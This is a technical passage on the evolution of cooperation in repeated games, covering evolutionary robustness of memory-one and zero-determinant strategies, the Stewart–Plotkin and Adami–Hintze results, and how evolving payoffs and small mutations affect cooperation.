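The proof avoids the usual difficulty of working out what p earns against itself. In an additive game, payoffs depend only on how often each player uses each action. We can therefore replace any opponent of a reactive strategy with one who chooses actions at random with the same frequencies, without changing either player's payoff. This random opponent earns the average of what the constant strategies earn, weighted by those frequencies, and so does a copy of p. If p is an equilibrium, this average has to equal the highest payoff that any constant strategy earns, so every action that a copy of p uses in the long run must earn that maximum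 when played constantly.

With two actions, there are three possible sets. Let p_C and p_D be the probabilities of cooperating after the opponent cooperates and defects, respectively. In the donation game, always cooperating earns Bp_C − C against p, and always defecting earns Bp_D. Comparing these payoffs gives the conditions directly.

| Actions used between copies | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Cooperate only | p_C = 1 and p_D ≤ 1 − C/B |
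| Defect only | p_D = 0 and p_C ≤ C/B |
| Both | p_C − p_D = C/B |

The first row is the partner condition given earlier, and the strategies in the last row are equalizers. None of the three counterexamples contradicts this theorem. The biased coin is reactive, but its Snowdrift game isn't additive because R + P differs from S + T. The strategy near win-stay lose-shift is for an additive game, but it isn't reactive, since it responds differently to the opponent's cooperation depending on its own last move. The switching strategy isn't reactive either, and its Stag Hunt game isn't additive.

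A theorem in *The co-evolution of direct, indirect and generalized reciprocity* (2024) has a similar form, although it covers games with discounting and a different set of strategies. For populations of more than two players, each equilibrium strategy it lists always defects, fixes a mutant's payoff, or is self-cooperating or self-defecting and meets further conditions.

Lesigang and her co-authors illustrate their theorem with a donation game that has a third, moderately generous action. Full cooperation gives the other player a benefit b₁ at a cost c₁, and the moderate action gives a smaller benefit b₂ at a smaller cost c₂. Three actions have seven non-empty subsets, so there are up to seven classes.

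Suppose b₁ = 3, c₁ = 1, b₂ = 2 and c₂ = 0.5. Two players who cooperate fully earn 2 each. Two players who open with moderation, then answer cooperation or moderation with moderation and defection with defection, earn 1.5 each. Against this strategy, always cooperating earns 1 and always defecting earns 0, so neither player can gain by becoming more or less generous alone.

An equilibrium can also mix two of the actions. Let X cooperate with probability 3/4 after cooperation and 1/4 after moderation, choose moderation the rest of the time, and answer defection with defection. Opponents who always cooperate, always moderate, or mix the two then all earn 1.75. X holds the opponent's payoff constant, as an equalizer does, but only for opponents who don't defect.

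If b₂ is negative, the third action is a costly punishment, and no equilibrium has both players punishing each other in every round. A player who always defected instead would save c₂ each round, and the worst the opponent could do in response is keep punishing.

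## Which strategies resist replacement in a finite population

Whether a player gains by switching strategy depends only on what that one player earns. In an evolving population, a new strategy also has to spread. As it spreads, its users meet each other more often, so what they earn from each other matters too.

The usual test in biology is evolutionary stability. A strategy p is evolutionarily stable if, for every other strategy q, either

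s(p, p) > s(q, p), or s(p, p) = s(q, p) and s(p, q) > s(q, q).

Memory-one strategies almost never pass this test. For example, the self-cooperators (1, 2/11, 1, 2/11) and (1, 0, 0, 1/4) both settle at cc against themselves and against each other, so all four payoffs are R and neither strict inequality can hold. Selection favours neither strategy, and a population drifts from one to the other by chance. Self-defectors drift among themselves in the same way, and so do self-alternators. Stewart and Plotkin therefore use a weaker test, which a strategy fails only if selection would favour a mutant's takeover.

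### The chance of a takeover

Suppose N players all use the same resident strategy until one switches to a mutant strategy. Players then copy each other until the mutant strategy dies out or spreads to everyone. If the mutation doesn't affect payoffs, each of the N players is equally likely to be the one whose strategy everyone ends up with, so the mutant takes over with probability 1/N. Stewart and Plotkin call the resident evolutionarily robust if no mutant takes over with probability greater than 1/N.

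They model the copying as an imitation process. Everyone plays everyone else, and at each step two players are picked at random. The first adopts the second's strategy with probability

1/(1 + exp[σ(first player's payoff − second player's payoff)]),

where the payoffs are totals over all opponents and σ is the strength of selection. At σ = 0 the choice is a coin toss. At σ = 1, a player copies someone who is one point ahead 73 per cent of the time, and someone who is one point behind 27 per cent of the time.

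Four payoffs determine the outcome. Write s_mr for what a mutant earns against a resident, s_rm for what the resident earns in that match, and s_mm and s_rr for what two mutants or two residents earn from each other. When there are j mutants, a mutant's total exceeds a resident's by

D(j) = (j − 1)s_mm + (N − j)s_mr − j s_rm − (N − j − 1)s_rr.

The next change in j is e^(−σD(j)) times as likely to be a loss of one mutant as a gain of one. Multiplying these ratios together gives the probability ρ of a takeover:

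1/ρ = 1 + e^(−σD(1)) + e^(−σ[D(1)+D(2)]) + … + e^(−σ[D(1)+…+D(N−1)]).

If D(j) is always zero, all N terms equal 1 and ρ = 1/N. (The exponent in Stewart and Plotkin's printed formula has the roles of mutant and resident reversed. The version above leads to the test that they go on to use.)

### Strong selection and the problem of ties

Now let N grow while σ stays fixed. The first mutant's disadvantage is then roughly N(s_rr − s_mr). If s_mr < s_rr, the second term in the formula for 1/ρ grows exponentially with N, so ρ falls far below 1/N. If s_mr > s_rr, the first few mutants do better than the residents and tend to multiply. No mutant has this early advantage exactly when

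s_mr ≤ s_rr for every mutant,

which is the Nash condition that Stewart and Plotkin use for strong selection.

This condition allows ties, which can leave the resident open to replacement. In the donation game with B = 3 and C = 1, generous tit-for-tat, (1, 2/3, 1, 2/3), is an equalizer, so a constant defector earns 2 against it, the same as residents earn from each other. But the resident earns −2/3 in that match. The formula gives D(j) = 2 + 2j/3, so defectors earn more than residents however many defectors there are. With N = 100 and σ = 1, a single defector takes over with probability 0.93.

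A population of defectors is vulnerable to a different tie. Under vanishing errors, a tit-for-tat player earns 0 against a constant defector, the same as defectors earn against each other, but two tit-for-tat players earn 1 from each other. The first tit-for-tat player therefore has no advantage, but later ones do. With the same N and σ, tit-for-tat replaces always defect with probability 0.41, compared with 0.01 for a neutral mutant. Stewart and Plotkin's strict inequalities exclude generous tit-for-tat but not always defect. They only cover mutants of a different type, and tit-for-tat is also a self-defector.

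### Weak selection

When σ is very small, chance can carry even a disadvantageous mutant to high numbers, so what mutants earn from each other matters for every mutant, not only for those that tie. To find the test for this case, replace each exponential e^(−x) in the formula by 1 − x. D(1) appears in N − 1 of the terms, D(2) in N − 2 of them, and so on, so ρ ≤ 1/N when

(N − 1)D(1) + (N − 2)D(2) + … + D(N − 1) ≤ 0.

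Adding up the coefficients of the four payoffs turns this into Stewart and Plotkin's test:

(N − 2)s_mm + (2N − 1)s_mr ≤ (N + 1)s_rm + 2(N − 2)s_rr.

For large N, the condition for residents to resist replacement becomes s_mm + 2s_mr ≤ s_rm + 2s_rr. Dividing both sides by 3 shows that mutants must not have a higher average payoff than residents when mutants make up a third of the population. Biologists call this the one-third law.

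Stewart and Plotkin describe this regime as the limit of large N with Nσ fixed. Nσ is the relevant product if payoffs are averaged over opponents. If payoffs are summed instead, D(j) grows with N, and the approximation requires N²σ to be small.

A robust strategy must therefore earn as much as possible against itself. If it doesn't, some mutants can match the residents' payoffs in mixed pairs and earn more when paired with each other, as tit-for-tat players do in a population of defectors. So no self-defector is robust. In the donation game no self-alternator is either, because two of them earn only (B − C)/2. Alternators can be robust under weak selection only in games where taking turns earns at least as much as mutual cooperation.

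### Robust zero-determinant strategies

Suppose that the resident is a self-cooperator, so that s_rr = R. Rewriting the test in terms of how far each payoff falls short of R gives

(N + 1)(R − s_rm) ≤ (2N − 1)(R − s_mr) + (N − 2)(R − s_mm).

A zero-determinant resident with κ = R fixes the ratio of the first two shortfalls. If the resident loses L, the mutant loses χL. Two copies of a mutant can't average more than R each, so the last term is never negative, and the test holds for every mutant if

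χ ≥ (N + 1)/(2N − 1).

The threshold for χ is 0.8 at N = 3, 0.58 at N = 10 and 0.51 at N = 100, approaching 1/2 as N grows. At N = 2 it is 1, which rules out every strategy with χ < 1. With two players, the test is s_mr ≤ s_rm, so only outscoring the other player counts, and a generous player never outscores its opponent. The upper limit is χ < 1 because tit-for-tat, at χ = 1, does not earn R against itself when players make errors.

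Stewart and Plotkin say that the condition is also necessary, but their proof covers only the direction above. Proving necessity requires a mutant that earns less than R against residents and R against copies of itself. A mutant with a long memory can do this by opening with a distinctive sequence of moves, then cooperating with anyone who opens the same way and defecting against everyone else. If χ is below the threshold, selection favours this mutant. A memory-one mutant can't do this exactly, because if it always cooperates after cc, it also settles at cc with the resident, where it earns R. It can come close when the resident reacts slowly (small φ).

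Zero-determinant strategies with κ < B − C are never robust. Let κ_m = B − C for the mutant and let κ_r be lower for the resident. For large N, the payoffs of two zero-determinant players reduce the test for a takeover to

χ_m(1 − χ_r) + 2χ_r(1 − χ_m) > 0.

If χ_m is between 1/2 and 1, this holds for every χ_r from −1 up to 1. For example, suppose B = 3 and C = 1, the residents are extortioners with χ = 1/2, and the mutant is a complier with χ = 2/3. When they meet, the extortioner earns 1 and the complier earns 0.5. But extortioners earn 0 from each other, so the first complier in a population of 100 earns a total of 49.5, while each extortioner earns 1.

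### The wider set

For other self-cooperators, λ is not zero and the mutant's shortfall is χL + λu, where u is the share of uneven rounds. The mutant can choose how it loses, within limits. In the donation game, the restrictions on u given earlier keep the ratio L/u between

(B − C − λ)/(1 + χ) and (B + C + λ)/(1 − χ).

The first value occurs when there are no dd rounds, and the second when there are no cc or dc rounds, or more generally whenever every uneven round is one in which the mutant exploits the resident. The test is linear in L/u, so it holds throughout the range if it holds at both ends. Substituting the two values gives

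λ ≥ [(B − C)/(3N)] × [N + 1 − (2N − 1)χ]
λ ≥ [(B + C)/(N − 2)] × [N + 1 − (2N − 1)χ].

Stewart and Plotkin state these as strict inequalities. When λ = 0, both reduce to the threshold on χ. Akin's two test opponents, (0, 1, 1, 1) and always defect, produce the two extremes. A mutant that recognises its own kind and plays one of these strategies against everyone else will therefore exploit any violation of the inequalities.

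For large N, the limits are (B − C)(1 − 2χ)/3 and (B + C)(1 − 2χ). The table below compares them with the limits for an equilibrium when B = 3 and C = 1. Each column shows the stricter of the two limits.

| Strategy | χ | λ | Lowest λ for an equilibrium | Lowest λ for robustness | Robust? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generous tit-for-tat, (1, 2/3, 1, 2/3) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | No |
| (1, 1/2, 1, 1/2) | 0.2 | 0 | −0.4 | 2.4 | No |
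| (1, 2/11, 1, 2/11) | 0.67 | 0 | −1.33 | −0.22 | Yes |
| Win-stay lose-shift, (1, 0, 0, 1) | −0.33 | 2.67 | 1.33 | 6.67 | No |
| (1, 0, 0, 1/4) | 0.33 | 3.33 | −0.67 | 1.33 | Yes |

All five are equilibria, but only two are robust under weak selection. The third and fifth have little in common except that both are slow to resume cooperation after mutual defection. In terms of the probabilities, the large-N conditions are

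p_dc ≤ [(2B + C)/(B + 2C)] × (1 − p_cd)
p_dd ≤ [(B − C)/(B + 2C)] × (1 − p_cd).

At B = 3 and C = 1, the two fractions are 1.4 and 0.4, compared with 3 and 2 in the equilibrium conditions. If p_cc = 1 and the other three probabilities are random, 17 per cent of strategies meet the robustness conditions and 71 per cent meet the equilibrium conditions.

Every robust strategy is generous in Stewart and Plotkin's sense. If χ were zero or negative, the second inequality would require λ to exceed B + C, but a self-cooperator's λ cannot exceed B + χC, which would then be at most B. At B = 3 and C = 1, the lowest possible χ in a large population is 1/9, which belongs to the strategy (1, 0, 0, 2/5). The value of χ determines how much of the damage from a lapse in cooperation falls on the mutant. If χ is low, the mutant loses little and the resident loses a lot, which leaves the mutant ahead once it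 is common.

### How win-stay lose-shift can be replaced

Win-stay lose-shift has χ = −C/B, so it cannot be robust under weak selection, however large the benefit of cooperation. When the robustness condition is written in terms of probabilities, the strategy's p_dd = 1 is always above the limit. It is still good in Akin's sense at B = 3 and C = 1.

Always defect does not replace win-stay lose-shift. A defector earns 1.5 against a win-stay lose-shift resident and holds the resident to −0.5, but defectors earn nothing from each other. A successful mutant has to exploit residents and also earn a reasonable amount against its own kind. The strategy (0, 0.95, 0, 0.3) does both.

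| | Against win-stay lose-shift | Against the mutant |
|---|---|---|
| Win-stay lose-shift earns | 2 | −0.17 |
| The mutant earns | 1.57 | 0.90 |

The mutant exploits win-stay lose-shift's cooperation after dd. When two mutants meet, one soon happens to cooperate while the other defects, and they keep those roles for about 20 rounds at a time, so each averages a payoff close to 1. In a population of 100, a lone mutant earns much less than the residents. Mutants earn more than residents once there are 29 of them, which is less than a third of the population, so the weak-selection test favours the mutant.

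The mutant's advantage is small. With σ = 0.0001, it takes over with probability 1.04 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for a neutral mutant. With σ = 1, it has practically no chance, because it would have to grow from one copy to 29 while selection worked against it. Stewart and Plotkin similarly found that, of ten million random memory-one mutants tested against win-stay lose-shift at σ = 1 and N = 100, none took over with probability above 1/N. Although they also write that some strategies can dominate win-stay lose-shift under strong selection and at higher mutation rates, the weakness that follows from χ < 0 matters mainly under weak selection.

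### The 2013 simulations

Stewart and Plotkin ran two main simulations, both with B = 3 and C = 1. Mutations were so rare that each mutant either took over or disappeared before the next one arose. The population therefore always had a single strategy, and the only step left to simulate was whether each new mutant replaced it, which was determined using ρ.

The first simulation allowed only zero-determinant strategies. It used a thousand populations of 100 players, with σ = 1. Each population began with an extortion strategy, so κ was 0 and χ was a random number between 0 and 1. Mutations drew a new κ from a distribution centred on its current value, and new values of χ and φ from the whole feasible range. The average κ moved from 0 towards B − C = 2, the value for generosity. Populations that started with negative χ also became generous.

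The second simulation allowed all memory-one strategies, with mutants drawn uniformly. Each run continued until mutants had taken over the population ten million times. Stewart and Plotkin measured how much time populations spent within a distance of 0.05 of various sets of strategies, a method Hilbe and his co-authors had used earlier. They divided this time by the time expected by chance, which is the set's share of the strategy space.

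In very small populations, extortion was common and generosity almost absent. As N increased, this reversed, and populations spent more than 100 times as long near the robust zero-determinant strategies as expected by chance. The neighbourhood of these strategies fills only about a thousandth of the space, so this amounts to roughly a tenth of the total time. Extortion strategies, and zero-determinant strategies as a whole, were rarer than expected by chance.

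These runs used Nσ = 100, which is not weak selection. The weak-selection test picked out the successful set, but it can't fully explain the success, since many other self-cooperators also resist mutants when selection is strong. Stewart and Plotkin point to a second advantage. A generous zero-determinant player X trails its opponent by

s_Y − s_X = (1 − χ)(R − s_X),

which is small when χ is close to 1. Such a player is never far behind anyone, so it can get established in many kinds of population. In a test with ten million random residents, a generous strategy with χ ≈ 0.99 took over with probability above 1/N in up to 96 per cent of cases. Win-stay lose-shift did so in 83 per cent. It did better than the generous strategy against some residents and worse against others. For example, it could displace always cooperate but not always defect, while the opposite was true of the generous strategy.

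Generosity was not the only successful approach in the simulations. When Stewart and Plotkin measured the time spent near individual good strategies, the most favoured were nearly all generous, but those around win-stay lose-shift also did very well. Hilbe and colleagues found that strategies resembling win-stay lose-shift soon dominated as populations grew, which they say partly explains why equalizers, and zero-determinant strategies in general, declined.

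### Adami and Hintze's objection

Press and Dyson had suggested that a zero-determinant player could dominate any opponent that evolves. Adami and Hintze (2013) argued in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* that such strategies would not last in a population. Their main example was the equalizer (0.99, 0.97, 0.02, 0.01), which fixes every opponent's average payoff at 2 under the conventional payoffs.

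An equalizer also limits copies of itself to a payoff of 2. Two win-stay lose-shift players earn 3 from each other, so win-stay lose-shift wins the evolutionary contest even though the equalizer beats it 2.45 to 2 in each match. In simulations with 1,024 players, win-stay lose-shift drove out equalizers whether they began as 40 or 60 per cent of the population. Extortioners earn even less from each other, only P.

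Adami and Hintze also let strategies mutate, starting from a population of equalizers. Over about 500 generations, the equalizer evolved into a cooperative strategy they call GC, approximately (0.935, 0.229, 0.266, 0.42). The equalizer beats GC when there are no mutations, but it did not persist here because most mutants of a zero-determinant strategy are not zero-determinant and do not share its advantages. In Stewart and Plotkin's coordinates, GC has κ = 2.73, χ = −0.08 and λ = 1.37. Its κ is close to R, as in a self-cooperator, but GC is not generous.

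Stewart and Plotkin's results agree with Adami and Hintze's for every strategy that both papers examined, although Stewart and Plotkin present them as contradictory. Equalizers have χ = 0 and extortioners have κ = P, so both fail the weak-selection test. The dispute is over strategies that Adami and Hintze left out. Adami and Hintze acknowledge that their equalizers form a two-dimensional part of a three-dimensional set, but they expect the third dimension to make no difference because it would raise the opponent's payoff.

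Contrary to that expectation, the threshold on χ also applies to the conventional payoffs, because its derivation uses only R and the fact that two players can't average more than R. The complier (1, 1/13, 1, 2/13), with χ = 2/3, is therefore robust. The table compares it with the equalizer in the same contests.

| | Against itself | Against always defect | Against win-stay lose-shift |
|---|---|---|---|
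| The equalizer earns | 2 | 0.75 (opponent 2) | 2.45 (opponent 2) |
| The complier earns | 3 | 0.86 (opponent 1.57) | 3 (opponent 3) |

The complier never wins a match, but it earns 3 against itself. It can replace always defect under weak selection and is neutral towards win-stay lose-shift. This fits Adami and Hintze's argument that a successful strategy has to do well against itself.

Adami and Hintze saw one way for an equalizer to survive, by recognising its own kind and cooperating with them. With a recognisable tag, the equalizer earns 3 from other tagged players and still holds a defector to 2, so it drives out always defect if it starts with more than 20 per cent of the population. If the defectors can also recognise and cooperate with each other, the figure rises to 69 per cent. Adami and Hintze expect this advantage to be brief, because opponents can evolve to copy the tag. Compliers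 with χ above the threshold need no tag, since they cooperate with any self-cooperator, and under weak selection they resist even mutants that recognise each other.

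## How evolving populations divide their time among the robust strategies

In the donation game, robust self-cooperators, self-defectors and self-alternators exist whenever B exceeds C, so robustness alone doesn't determine how often a population uses each type. A population also doesn't keep one robust strategy forever. It drifts among strategies of the same type until it reaches one that some mutant can exploit, and then it switches to another strategy.

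Stewart and Plotkin use the size of each strategy type's robust set to estimate how much time a population spends at that type. Random mutants land near a large set more often, and a population takes longer to drift out of it.

### Measuring the robust sets

Self-cooperators have p_cc = 1, so their other three probabilities form a cube with sides of length 1. The size of the robust set is the share of this cube that satisfies the two robustness conditions. Write r for B/C and x for 1 − p_cd. The conditions are then p_dc < rx and p_dd < (r − 1)x. For each x, the allowed values form a rectangle with sides rx and (r − 1)x, except that neither side can be longer than 1. At r = 3, the first side reaches 1 at x = 1/3 and the second at x = 1/2, so the volume is

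∫ from 0 to 1/3 of (3x)(2x) dx + ∫ from 1/3 to 1/2 of 2x dx + ∫ from 1/2 to 1 of 1 dx
= 2/27 + 5/36 + 1/2 = 77/108 ≈ 0.713.

The sets of robust self-defectors and self-alternators are simpler. For self-defectors, the rectangle has sides 1 − (r − 1)p_dc and 1 − rp_dc, so its area falls to zero at p_dc = 1/r. The robust self-alternators form a single rectangle.

| Robust set | Size | B/C = 3 | B/C = 1.25 |
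|---|---|---|---|
| Self-cooperators, r ≥ 2 | 1 − 1/[2(r − 1)] − (r − 1)/(6r²) | 0.713 | |
| Self-cooperators, r ≤ 2 | (r − 1)(3r² − 1)/(6r²) | | 0.098 |
| Self-defectors | (2r + 1)/(6r²) | 0.130 | 0.373 |
| Self-alternators | 2(r − 1)/(r + 1)² | 0.250 | 0.099 |

Robust self-cooperators and robust self-defectors have equal volumes when r² = r + 1, which makes B/C the golden ratio, about 1.62. Above this ratio the self-cooperators fill more of their cube, and below it the self-defectors do.

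The figures for self-alternators are areas, so they can't be compared directly with the volumes. As in their 2013 paper, Stewart and Plotkin therefore count the strategies within a small distance δ of each set, which multiplies a volume by about δ and an area by about δ². With δ = 0.01 and B/C = 3, the strategies within δ of the robust self-cooperators fill 0.7 per cent of the strategy space, and those within δ of the robust self-alternators fill only 0.0025 per cent.

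### The three-state chain

As in their earlier simulations, Stewart and Plotkin assume that mutations are rare, so the population uses one strategy at a time. They ignore the time it spends away from the three types, which leaves a Markov chain with three states. For each type, g is the probability that the population enters it next, and h is the probability that the next mutant ends the population's stay there.

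The paper calculates g for each type by multiplying the size of the robust set's neighbourhood by the average probability that a robust strategy of that type replaces a randomly chosen memory-one strategy, then rescaling the three values to add up to 1. The printed formula has an integral in place of the average, which would count the volume twice. The paper calculates h by averaging the probability that a random mutant replaces a random member of the type. This average includes non-robust members because drift can carry the population to them.

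In the long run, a population must enter each type as often as it leaves. If Π_C is the share of time at self-cooperators, departures from that type occur at the rate Π_C h_C. Arrivals occur at the total rate of departures from all types, multiplied by g_C. So each share is proportional to g/h, and

Π_C = (g_C/h_C) / (g_C/h_C + g_D/h_D + g_A/h_A),

where D and A stand for self-defectors and self-alternators.

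A larger robust volume V raises g, and it lowers h because fewer members of the type are open to replacement. For a rough estimate, suppose that all robust strategies are equally good at taking over, and that mutants can replace only the non-robust members, all with equal ease. Then g/h is proportional to V/(1 − V). If we leave out self-alternators, populations would spend 94 per cent of their time at self-cooperators when B/C = 3 and 15 per cent when B/C = 1.25. Stewart and Plotkin's full calculation uses the actual takeover probabilities.

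In the simulations, populations spent more than 97 per cent of their time at the three types, across a tenfold range of payoffs. With δ = 0.01, the neighbourhoods of these types together fill only about 2 per cent of the strategy space. The shares of time predicted by the chain closely matched the simulated ones. But the simulations shared the chain's main assumptions, including rare mutations and mutants drawn uniformly from the whole space, so they mostly test the simplification to three states.

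*Group reciprocity and the evolution of stereotyping* applies the same idea to players who judge others by their group. In its model, when mutations are rare and global, the long-run rate of cooperation depends on how robust cooperative strategies are compared with non-cooperative ones.

### When the payoffs evolve too

Stewart and Plotkin's main use for the chain was to explain an experiment in which B and C also evolve. Each player has a strategy and its own values of B and C. Half of all mutations replace the strategy with a random one. The other half change B by up to 0.1 in either direction and adjust C so that

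B = 1.25C + 1.75.

Stewart and Plotkin simulated 100,000 populations of 100 players, with σ = 1, starting at B = 3 and C = 1. At first only strategies could evolve, and most populations were cooperating when they reached equilibrium. Once payoffs could evolve as well, B and C rose and defectors soon took over.

Selection raises B and C because self-cooperators earn B − C from each other. A mutant with B = 3.1 has C = 1.08, so it earns 2.02 per round instead of 2. Over 99 opponents, this advantage adds up to 1.98 points, which gives the mutant an 86 per cent chance of taking over, by the formula from the last section. A mutation in the opposite direction has practically no chance. In a population of defectors, everyone earns 0 whatever B and C are, so B and C drift without any selection pressure to fall again.

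But as C rises, B/C falls towards 1.25, and robust self-cooperators become scarcer.

| C | B | B − C | B/C | Robust self-cooperators | Robust self-defectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0.713 | 0.130 |
| 2 | 4.25 | 2.25 | 2.13 | 0.514 | 0.194 |
| 5 | 8 | 3 | 1.6 | 0.261 | 0.273 |
| 10 | 14.25 | 4.25 | 1.43 | 0.178 | 0.316 |

Each mutation that spreads among cooperators makes them slightly better off but narrows the range of strategies that can keep defectors out. This narrowing doesn't lower any player's payoff at the time, because the conditions on p_cd, p_dc and p_dd affect payoffs only once a defector appears.

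The average payoff often fell too, even though the payoff from mutual cooperation rose. The average is roughly (B − C) times the share of populations that cooperate. At C = 5, for example, B − C is one and a half times its starting value, so the average payoff is lower than at the start if the cooperating share has fallen by more than a third. How far the average payoff falls depends on the slope of the line relating B to C.

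### From the Prisoner's Dilemma to the Snowdrift game

A second experiment used the variant in which a lone cooperator recovers a fraction f of the benefit, so S = fB − C. Mutations could change f independently, from 0 to 1. Cooperation collapsed as before, but then f rose until it passed C/B, which turned the game into a Snowdrift game. Self-alternators took over, f reached its maximum, and B and C kept rising.

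A higher f makes no difference to players who are always at cc or dd, but it helps the few who are still being exploited. It also directly benefits self-alternators, because when two of them play each other, each is exploited every second round. The increase makes alternation more robust as well.

At f = 1, the payoffs are R = S = B − C, T = B and P = 0. Two self-alternators average B − C/2, more than the B − C from mutual cooperation. As in any Snowdrift game with this property, every self-alternator is an equilibrium and no self-defector is. No self-cooperator is robust either, because the strict condition (T − R)p_dc < (R − S)(1 − p_cd) would require p_dc to be negative. Self-alternators form only a two-dimensional set, but no other robust strategies compete with them.

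### Variants in which cooperation survives

The collapse depends on what mutations can do to the payoffs. Stewart and Plotkin tried several alternatives.

| Mutations | Effect of selection on payoffs | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| B changes and C stays at 1 | B rises | Cooperation remains stable |
| B and C change with slope 0.75, starting at B = 6 and C = 5 | Both fall, until C reaches 0 | Self-cooperators replace self-defectors |
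| A player's mutation changes the benefit its opponents receive, along with its own cost | Both fall | Cooperation spreads, although B − C shrinks |
| A player's mutation changes its own benefit and its opponents' cost | Both rise | Cooperation collapses |

In the third variant, a mutant gains by lowering its own cost of cooperating, but its opponents receive less benefit. Everyone ends up with a smaller reward for mutual cooperation. Cooperation still becomes more robust because B/C rises, and whether B/C rises or falls matters more than the size of the reward.

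Cooperation also declined, to varying extents, with slopes of 1.5, 1.75 and 2. B/C cannot fall below the slope in these runs, so for slopes above 1.62, robust self-cooperators always fill more of their cube than robust self-defectors do. The volumes alone therefore suggest only a partial decline at those slopes.

The collapse also occurred when payoff mutations were a thousand times rarer than strategy mutations, and with σ = 0.01, which Stewart and Plotkin call weak selection. No self-defecting strategy is robust under weak selection, but self-defectors still took over, probably because selection wasn't weak enough for that result to apply (N²σ was 100).

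Stewart and Plotkin suggest marine bacteria of the family Vibrionaceae, which share molecules that collect iron, as a possible biological example. Mutations in how a bacterium makes these molecules change its contribution, while mutations in how it takes them up can raise both its benefit and its metabolic cost. Defectors are common in these populations, as the model predicts, though other explanations could fit equally well.

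Evolving payoffs can also end a dilemma. Király, Varga and Garay (2026), in *Evolutionary path from a prisoner’s dilemma to a harmony game via hawk–dove games*, model predators that hunt in pairs and either stalk or chase their prey. Body size determines the payoffs and evolves more slowly than behaviour. In their example, the game changes from a Prisoner's Dilemma to a hawk–dove game (another name for Snowdrift) and then to a harmony game, in which individual and group interests agree. The predators don't remember earlier rounds, so the change doesn't depend on reciprocity.

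### When mutations are small

In the chain, a mutant can be any memory-one strategy. If mutants differ only slightly from residents, fewer of them can have an advantage over a resident strategy. A strategy is locally robust if no small mutation gives an advantage, so every robust strategy is locally robust, but a locally robust strategy may not be robust.

Suppose the resident is a self-cooperator in the donation game, and a mutant defects once after mutual cooperation but otherwise plays like the resident. Until both return to cc, the mutant saves C each time it defects, including the first time, and loses B each time the resident defects. The resident strategy is therefore locally robust if the resident's expected number of defections over this period, divided by the mutant's, is at least C/B. *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game* (LaPorte, Hilbe and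 Nowak, 2023) gives an equivalent condition as an explicit formula.

With B = 3 and C = 1, the strategy (1, 0.6, 0.5, 1) is locally robust but not an equilibrium. After a single lapse, the mutant defects 1.96 times on average and the resident 0.84 times, so the mutant saves 1.96 through its own defections but loses 2.53 through the resident's. A constant defector, however, earns 2.14 against the strategy, more than the 2 that residents earn from each other.

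LaPorte and colleagues study small mutations with adaptive dynamics, a method that treats evolution as continuous movement through the strategy space. The population moves in the direction that would most increase a mutant's payoff against residents. For p_cc, for example,

dp_cc/dt = ∂s(q, p)/∂q_cc, evaluated at q = p,

and the other three probabilities follow the same rule. In the donation game, these paths come in pairs. If a population can move along one path, another can follow its mirror image backwards, where the mirror image of p is

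(1 − p_dd, 1 − p_dc, 1 − p_cd, 1 − p_cc).

The mirror image of a locally robust self-cooperator is a self-defector that is not locally robust, and vice versa, so the locally robust shares of the two cubes add up to 1. At B/C = 10, robust self-cooperators fill 0.929 of their cube and robust self-defectors fill 0.035 of theirs. The locally robust shares are at least that large, so locally robust self-cooperators outnumber locally robust self-defectors by at least 13 to 1.

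If volume determined where populations go, almost all would end up cooperating. At this ratio, LaPorte and colleagues followed the paths from a grid of 6,561 starting strategies, stopping each path when it reached the boundary of the strategy space.

| End of the path | Starting points | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Self-cooperators | 1,835 | 28% |
| Self-defectors | 1,375 | 21% |
| Elsewhere on the boundary | 2,964 | 45% |
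| Equalizers | 387 | 6% |

Cooperation leads defection by only 4 to 3. Selection initially lowers all four probabilities of cooperating at half of the starting points and raises all four at 22 per cent. A player gains from cooperating only if the opponent responds to it, and many strategies on the grid respond too weakly or in the wrong direction. A large robust set doesn't help a population that is moving away from it. The comparison is limited because a real population that reaches some other part of the boundary would not stop there, so some of the 2,964 paths could still lead to cooperation or defection.

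Stewart and Plotkin (2015), in *The Evolvability of Cooperation under Local and Non-Local Mutations*, simulated populations until they reached a robust type. They tested a million random starting strategies under three kinds of mutation: redrawing all four probabilities, redrawing one of them, or changing one by 0.001. Small mutations made self-defectors easier to reach and self-cooperators harder to reach. At intermediate payoffs, they also made the chance of reaching self-alternators comparable to that of the other two types. This can't be predicted from the volumes, since self-alternators form a set with one dimension fewer.

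Small mutations also make populations slower to leave each type. The simulations use a public goods game with the payoffs of a donation game, and one pair of runs sets b = 1.5 and c = 1, which corresponds to B/C = 3. Starting from always defect, the population with larger mutations switched types rapidly, while the one with small mutations switched between defection and cooperation only once in ten million mutations. So with small mutations, cooperation is harder to reach but lasts longer once it arises, and a population's starting point can matter for a very long time.

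*The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation* (García and Traulsen, 2012) likewise found that replacing uniform mutations with more restricted ones reduced cooperation, both in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and in a public goods game with punishment. However, the collapse under evolving payoffs also occurred when Stewart and Plotkin limited strategy mutations to changes of at most 0.01, so it doesn't depend on large jumps.

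The two studies of small mutations differ on whether equalizers are stable. Stewart and Plotkin call them unstable, but in LaPorte and colleagues' study some evolutionary paths end at them. LaPorte and colleagues also examined strategies with p_cd = p_dc, which depend only on how many players cooperated, and found that some equalizers attract nearby paths while others repel them. A finite population is unlikely to stay long even at the attracting ones, since equalizers are neutral towards every mutant.

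Two papers by the same group extend this analysis. Balabanova, Duong and Hilbe (2024), in *Adaptive dynamics of direct reciprocity with N rounds of memory*, prove that paths come in forward and backward pairs for any length of memory. Balabanova, Duong and Hilbe (2026), in *Adaptive dynamics of alternating prisoner's dilemma with memory N*, find that when players take turns and remember one round, two quantities stay constant along every path. This confines each population to a two-dimensional surface in the four-dimensional space, so its starting point matters even more.

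### How populations leave defection

If small mutations first lead most populations to defection, what happens next depends on how they leave it. Self-defectors are neutral towards one another, so selection cannot start the move away from defection. In Hilbe and colleagues' account of zero-determinant strategies, the population drifts among strategies with κ = P until χ becomes positive, which makes the residents extortioners. An opponent then gains by cooperating, so more cooperative mutants can spread.

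To test this, Hilbe and colleagues excluded all mutants close to extortion strategies. Although extortioners earn less from each other than players of any other zero-determinant strategy do, excluding them lowered average payoffs at every population size, and large populations almost never reached cooperation. In the chain, extortioners raise h for self-defectors.

### Investment that levels off

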